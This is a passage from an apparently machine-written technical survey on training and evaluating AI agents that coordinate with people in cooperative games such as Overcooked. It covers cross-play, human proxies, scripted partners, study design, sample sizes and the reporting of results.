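When paired with a human proxy, PECAN scored higher than earlier methods in all five original kitchens. Lou and colleagues then gave the cooperator random or deliberately wrong labels in Asymmetric Advantages, and its score dropped sharply. A cooperator that had settled on one compromise would play the same way whatever the label, so the drop suggests that PECAN's cooperator was using the labels.

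In a study comparing PECAN with Maximum Entropy Population, 15 people gave PECAN higher ratings for adapting to them. In Asymmetric Advantages, the PECAN agent served 12.25 soups, taking 57% of its soups from one pot and 43% from the other, while the Maximum Entropy Population agent served 6.75 and took 89% from a single pot. But the network can only label a partner from earlier games, so it has no information about a stranger in their first game together. Skill is also a poor guide to preferences, since two equally skilled cooks may move around the kitchen in opposite directions.

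*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* lets the cooperator work out how to respond during the game. One part of the policy chooses among five or six "skills", and another part carries out the chosen skill. Without further incentives, the skills tend to collapse into one dominant behaviour. Training therefore adds a bonus for skills whose action probabilities differ from the average over all skills:

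$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,k)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where k is the chosen skill. If three equally likely skills in the meeting game go to A, B and C, each earns a bonus of ln 3, or 1.10. If all three go to A, the bonus is 0. Like other bonuses based on actions, it can also reward differences that don't matter to the partner.

With unfamiliar simulated partners, this agent averaged 115.4 points in Coordination Ring, compared with 83.9 for a single-level policy trained with the same partners. In Forced Coordination, the difference was within the variation between partners' skill levels. In a study with 24 people, the agent scored higher than another method that uses skills in all five kitchens, by 30% to 75% according to the average scores, although the paper's text gives 22% to 47%. That was the study's only comparison, so it can't show whether people would notice an advantage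 over a single-level policy.

Extra information about the partner doesn't always help, as Liang and colleagues found when they gave their cooperator the partner's latent vector. Before adding labels or specialists, a designer can train a separate best response to each of a few very different partners and compare the best responses' scores with the cooperator's. If the gap is small, one policy is enough. If it is large, the cooperator may need longer training, or a memory if it has none, before a more complicated method.

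Even with a perfect set of specialists, an agent must still choose which one to use first. Ni and colleagues' agent starts each game with a randomly chosen specialist. In the meeting game, it could expect to score 9.33 with every partner if it identified its partner after one round. Starting with the specialist for A people would raise the average across all partners to 9.70, but lower the score with B and C people to 9.

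## Testing whether the data covered new people

A cooperator that plays well with every partner in its training population may still fail with a new one, so the designer has to test it with partners it has never practised with. These can be agents from other training runs, a human proxy, scripted partners, partners chosen because they need different responses, or new people. The tests without new people are easier to run and help to find faults early, but a cooperator can score well on any of them and still be useless to many people.

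### Agents from other training runs

Cross-play needs only a few agents trained by the same method from different random starts. A good score shows that an agent doesn't depend on the habits of its own run, but it may still depend on habits that all the runs share. In the meeting game, suppose every run produces an agent that opens at A and goes to B after a miss. Any two of these agents score 10 together, but each scores 0 with a C person.

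Researchers often report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but a small gap can also mislead. In Kang and colleagues' state-blocking experiments, Maximum Entropy Population had a gap of only 5 points in Forced Coordination because it scored poorly in both tests, with 38 points in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

A cooperator's score is also misleadingly high when its test partners are made by the same procedure as its training partners. In the landing game of Simmons and colleagues, the cooperators trained with fictitious co-play and with the population of 46 agents both scored clearly lower with other kinds of partner. The cooperator trained with human limits came a close second of four across all four kinds of partner, but it would have come last if the researchers had tested each cooperator only with the kind it trained with.

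A fairer test gives every cooperator the same mixed set of partners. Kang and colleagues pair each cooperator with partners from several methods, then average its scores without the partners from its own method. Each cooperator is therefore still scored on a slightly different set, and a method that produces weak partners benefits because its cooperator's average excludes them. Simmons and colleagues avoid this by comparing two cooperators only on kinds of partner that neither trained with.

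### Human proxies

A good score with a human proxy shows that the cooperator can cope with a partner who is slower and less precise than a self-play agent. It is much weaker evidence that the cooperator can cope with the variety among people, because a proxy usually imitates very few of them. Zhang and colleagues built their test proxies from five recordings per kitchen, and only three in Forced Coordination. With two players in each recording, a proxy imitates at most ten people. If 5% of people share a habit, a group of ten has only a 40% chance of including someone with it.

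A proxy can even reverse the ranking of two cooperators. Suppose a designer tests them with the pooled partner from the meeting game, which draws a new place at random every round.

| Cooperator | Score with the pooled proxy | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to A | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Opens at A, then goes wherever the partner last went | 5.7 | 9.7 |

The cooperator that never adapts wins this test, because following the proxy's random choices loses points.

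The bias grows when designers also use the same recordings to build a training partner, as Dizdarević and colleagues did for one of their Hanabi agents. Designers should therefore divide the recordings by person before building anything, so that nobody's habits appear in both the training and test data.

Separate recordings don't completely remove the bias. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with one clone can exploit a test that uses another, presumably because clones built in the same way share weaknesses. The agent from human-adaptive sampling showed no great advantage over the clone-trained agent when paired with their test proxy, but it scored far more when paired with people in Counter Circuit.

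### Scripted partners with fixed habits

A script tests a narrow ability, such as whether the cooperator can help someone who only fetches plates. If the cooperator scores badly, the designer knows exactly which habit to add to the training data. This makes scripts the best of the cheap tests for finding a particular gap. However, they only cover habits the designer has thought of, and most don't adapt as people do.

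The choice of scripts can also determine which method scores best. Among the methods that Teiletche and colleagues compared in Overcooked, CoMeDi scored lowest with the scripted cook who fills and starts pots and highest with the two who serve soup. Testing with only the first script would have led to the opposite conclusion about CoMeDi from testing with only the other two. Teiletche and colleagues guarded against one form of bias by fixing their scripts in advance and never showing them to the language model that generated the training partners.

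A designer can also look at a cooperator's score with its most difficult scripted partner, but interpreting that score requires knowing the best score possible with that partner. A score of 36 is a success if a best response would score 40, but if a best response would score 300, the training data probably lacks a partner like that.

### Partners chosen for best-response diversity

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues select test partners that require different best responses. A cooperator can't do well with all of them by playing one way, so a good score is evidence that it can respond in several ways. Wang and colleagues found that these partners behaved more diversely than those in earlier tests and led to a wider range of scores.

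They then ranked five training methods by their results with these partners and by their results with people. The Spearman correlation compares two such rankings:

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of methods and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of method i. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 1.00 in one kitchen and 0.90 in another, where two neighbouring methods swapped places. Two random rankings of five methods have a correlation of at least 0.90 only 4% of the time. The rankings from the other sets of test partners matched the human results less closely.

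This makes partners chosen for best-response diversity the most promising substitute for people so far. But they are chosen from candidates the designer has built, so the test leaves out any strategy missing from those candidates. Unless the designer weights the partners, a response that one person in fifty needs also counts as much as one that half of all people need. The test's average is then a poor estimate of the average with people, even if it ranks the methods correctly.

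### Whether cheap tests predict results with people

Zhang and colleagues' method, CECP, came first in all their Overcooked tests, which were cross-play, games with human proxies and games with people. In Kang and colleagues' tests, one method also came first each time, but the order of the others changed a great deal. The table compares average cross-play scores with the number of deliveries in games with people, both over the five original kitchens.

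| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Generative partners | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 108 | 2.1 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.03. Much of the disagreement comes from the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where plain self-play does very well in cross-play. Leaving it out of the cross-play average raises the correlation to 0.46. The delivery counts may also include only the agent's own deliveries, so they are an imperfect measure of the team's success.

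E3T did much better with people than expected from its cross-play score, as it had in the study by Jha and colleagues. This may be because E3T's partly random training partners prepare an agent better for human mistakes than for another agent's conventions.

Proxy tests also have a mixed record. Liang and colleagues found that adding a generative model to a simulated population improved results with both the proxy and people, usually more with people. GOAT outperformed GAMMA in the proxy test, but tests with people confirmed that lead in only one of two kitchens.

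Human studies can also disagree, so a cheap test can't be expected to match them perfectly. Liang and colleagues published two rounds of tests with people, and six kinds of agent appeared in both. The rankings of these agents in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.94 in each kitchen. Some scores still changed a lot. One agent fell from 77.8 points to 57.9 in Counter Circuit, perhaps because the researchers had retrained it or the participants differed. The order of methods therefore seems fairly repeatable with people, and chance in human tests is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement in the table above.

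The agreement about winners also deserves some caution, because in both cases the winner was the researchers' own method, and a paper is less likely to appear if its method wins in simulation and then loses with people. For now, tests in simulation are good enough to reject weak agents and choose a few candidates, but they can't replace a final test with people.

#### A study designed to answer the question

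Simmons and colleagues have planned a study to measure how well cross-play predicts teamwork with people. As of October 2026, they had ethical approval but had not yet run the study.

They plan to recruit 100 people through their university, regardless of gaming ability. Each person will play 20 landing games alone, 20 with each of the four kinds of cooperator in random order, and 20 more alone. A game lasts about ten seconds, so each session involves about 20 minutes of play. Colours identify the agents, so people can rank them afterwards and say whether the best and the worst supported what the person was trying to do.

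The researchers will train ten cooperators of each kind, and ten people will play with each one. They will analyse the average score y_ij of person i with kind j using the model

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_j+u_i+v_{j,k_i}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

- β₀ is the score that a typical person reaches with the reference kind of cooperator.
- β_j is the change in score from using kind j instead.
- u_i is how far person i is above or below the typical person.
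- v is how far the particular cooperator that this person met, number k_i, is above or below others of its kind.
- ε is the remaining variation.

Without u, differences in people's skill could hide differences between agents. Without v, one lucky training run could make a whole method look good.

The study will be a limited test of cross-play, because three of the four kinds of cooperator had almost the same cross-play average. The only clear prediction is that the fourth, which trained with a single partner learning alongside it, will come last, and a random ranking would put it last one time in four.

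### How to run a study with people

The published studies and this plan suggest the following procedure.

1. Recruit people whose play the designer hasn't used for training, for building proxies or for choosing settings.
2. Choose layouts with more than one workable strategy. Kitchens like Asymmetric Advantages, where plain self-play already does well, do little to separate good coordination from bad.
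3. Let everyone learn the controls and play alone first, and record which route, recipe or job they choose.
4. Have each person play with every kind of agent in random order, without telling them which is which.
5. Use several separately trained agents of each kind. Liang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used five, and Zhang and colleagues eight.
6. Record scores, collisions and each player's share of the work, and ask for ratings after every game.
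7. Decide on the main comparisons and the rules for excluding games before looking at the results, and report the results with and without the excluded games.

Random order matters because people improve during a study. In the study by Liang and colleagues, scores rose over successive games. If everyone had played with the same agent last, practice would have raised that agent's scores. Randomising the order doesn't remove every effect of order, since someone who has just played with a clumsy agent may be more cautious with the next one.

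The games people play alone measure their skill and show what they prefer before an agent has influenced them. Without these games, someone who prefers C but gives in to an agent at A would seem to prefer A. Some preferences only appear when people play together, so a few games with another person would be even better.

#### Why scores need ratings beside them

People can hide an agent's faults by working around them, for example by doing most of the cooking themselves. Liang and colleagues collected ratings because a team can score well while the person finds the agent exhausting. An agent may also earn points by doing the work itself, without coordinating at all. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent "did everything by himself" and overlooked the onions the participant had put on the counter for it.

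Zhang and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with specific statements, for example that the agent adapted to them, frequently got in their way or was frustrating. These answers are more useful for finding gaps in the data than a single overall rating. If people say an agent got in their way, the designer can look for the collisions in the recordings and check which routes the training partners used.

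However, ratings can't replace scores, because people may like an agent that is polite but slow, as they did in the study by Jha and colleagues. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery, which is a useful third measure because it doesn't depend on people's opinions.

### How many people to test

Even a careful study can miss a strategy by chance. If 5% of people use a strategy, a random group of 40 has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of them and a 68% chance of including at most two. Most studies of this size therefore provide very little evidence about how well the cooperator serves these people.

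| People tested | Expected number using the strategy | Chance of none | Chance of at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 13% | 68% |
| 80 | 4 | 2% | 23% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 181 | 9 | under 0.1% | 0.5% |

If 5% of people use a strategy, a study needs 181 participants in each kitchen to have a 95% chance of testing at least five people who use it. The study by Zhang and colleagues had only about 36 participants per kitchen, so it had a 16% chance of missing such a strategy entirely in a given kitchen.

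A designer can give fewer people the full test by screening them first. For example, 200 people could play one short game alone, and the designer could then invite everyone with an unusual strategy but only some of the others. About ten of those invited would use the 5% strategy. They would be overrepresented in the full test, so the designer has to reduce their weight to 5% when calculating the overall average.

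Playing more games with each person doesn't solve the problem, because ten games with one C person still show how only one C person plays. The extra games can also make the results look more certain than they are. Liang and colleagues report that fictitious co-play averaged 26.24 points in Counter Circuit, with a standard error of 0.96. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, every score was a multiple of 20, so an average of 26.24 implies a standard deviation of at least 9.3. A standard error of 0.96 would then require more than 90 independent measurements, but only 80 people took part. Simmons and colleagues point out that treating every game as independent can make confidence intervals several times too narrow, and they average the games of each pairing first.

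### Why the average is not enough

Suppose 28 A people, 10 B people and 2 C people play the meeting game with two cooperators, one trained only with A and B partners and the other with all three kinds. The results are as follows.

| Measure | Trained without C | Trained with C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 9.25 | 9.70 |
| Average of the lowest tenth (four people) | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Average with C people | 0 | 9.0 |

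A standard paired test of the overall averages gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report no significant difference. But one cooperator is useless to both C people. The designer can detect the problem from the lowest tenth, even without knowing that C people exist, and can see who is affected from the average by strategy.

Low scores can also come from lack of skill. In Simmons and colleagues' solo landing games, people's scores averaged 77 with a standard deviation of 211, so some people would probably be in the lowest tenth with any agent. A designer can distinguish lack of skill from an unfamiliar strategy by comparing how each person scores with one agent to their average with the others. A beginner does badly with every agent, while someone with an unfamiliar strategy does badly only with agents that weren't trained for it.

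A useful report would therefore give three results besides the average: the spread across people, the average of the lowest tenth, and the average for each strategy people used, with the number of people in each group. A standard error doesn't show the spread, because it shrinks as more people take part even if they differ just as much.

Published studies seldom report scores for the lowest-scoring tenth of people or for each observed strategy. Liang and colleagues give averages with standard errors, and Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also compare methods by their averages, but none of the three reports either breakdown. Yu and colleagues came closer by reporting separate scores for people who preferred onions. Sarkar and colleagues identified the conventions that individual players followed, but used them mainly to describe the players. Simmons and colleagues plan to compare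 age groups and levels of gaming experience, which may show who has trouble with an agent but not which strategy the agent failed to handle.

### From symptoms to gaps in the data

These patterns suggest where to look first. Watching a few of the games concerned is the quickest way to confirm the cause.

| Symptom | Likely gap in the training data |
|---|---|
| High self-play score, low cross-play score | Partners follow only one convention |
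| High score with new partners of the same kind, lower with other kinds | Partners share habits produced by their training procedure |
| High score with a proxy, low score with people | Partners imitate too few people, or blend them into one |
| A few people score near zero with this agent but normally with others | A rare strategy is missing |
| Beginners do much worse with this agent than with others | Partners are all skilled, or never make mistakes |
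| Good scores but many collisions and poor ratings | Partners always gave way, so the agent never had to |
| Very different results from separately trained agents | The partner population is too small, or varies too much from run to run |
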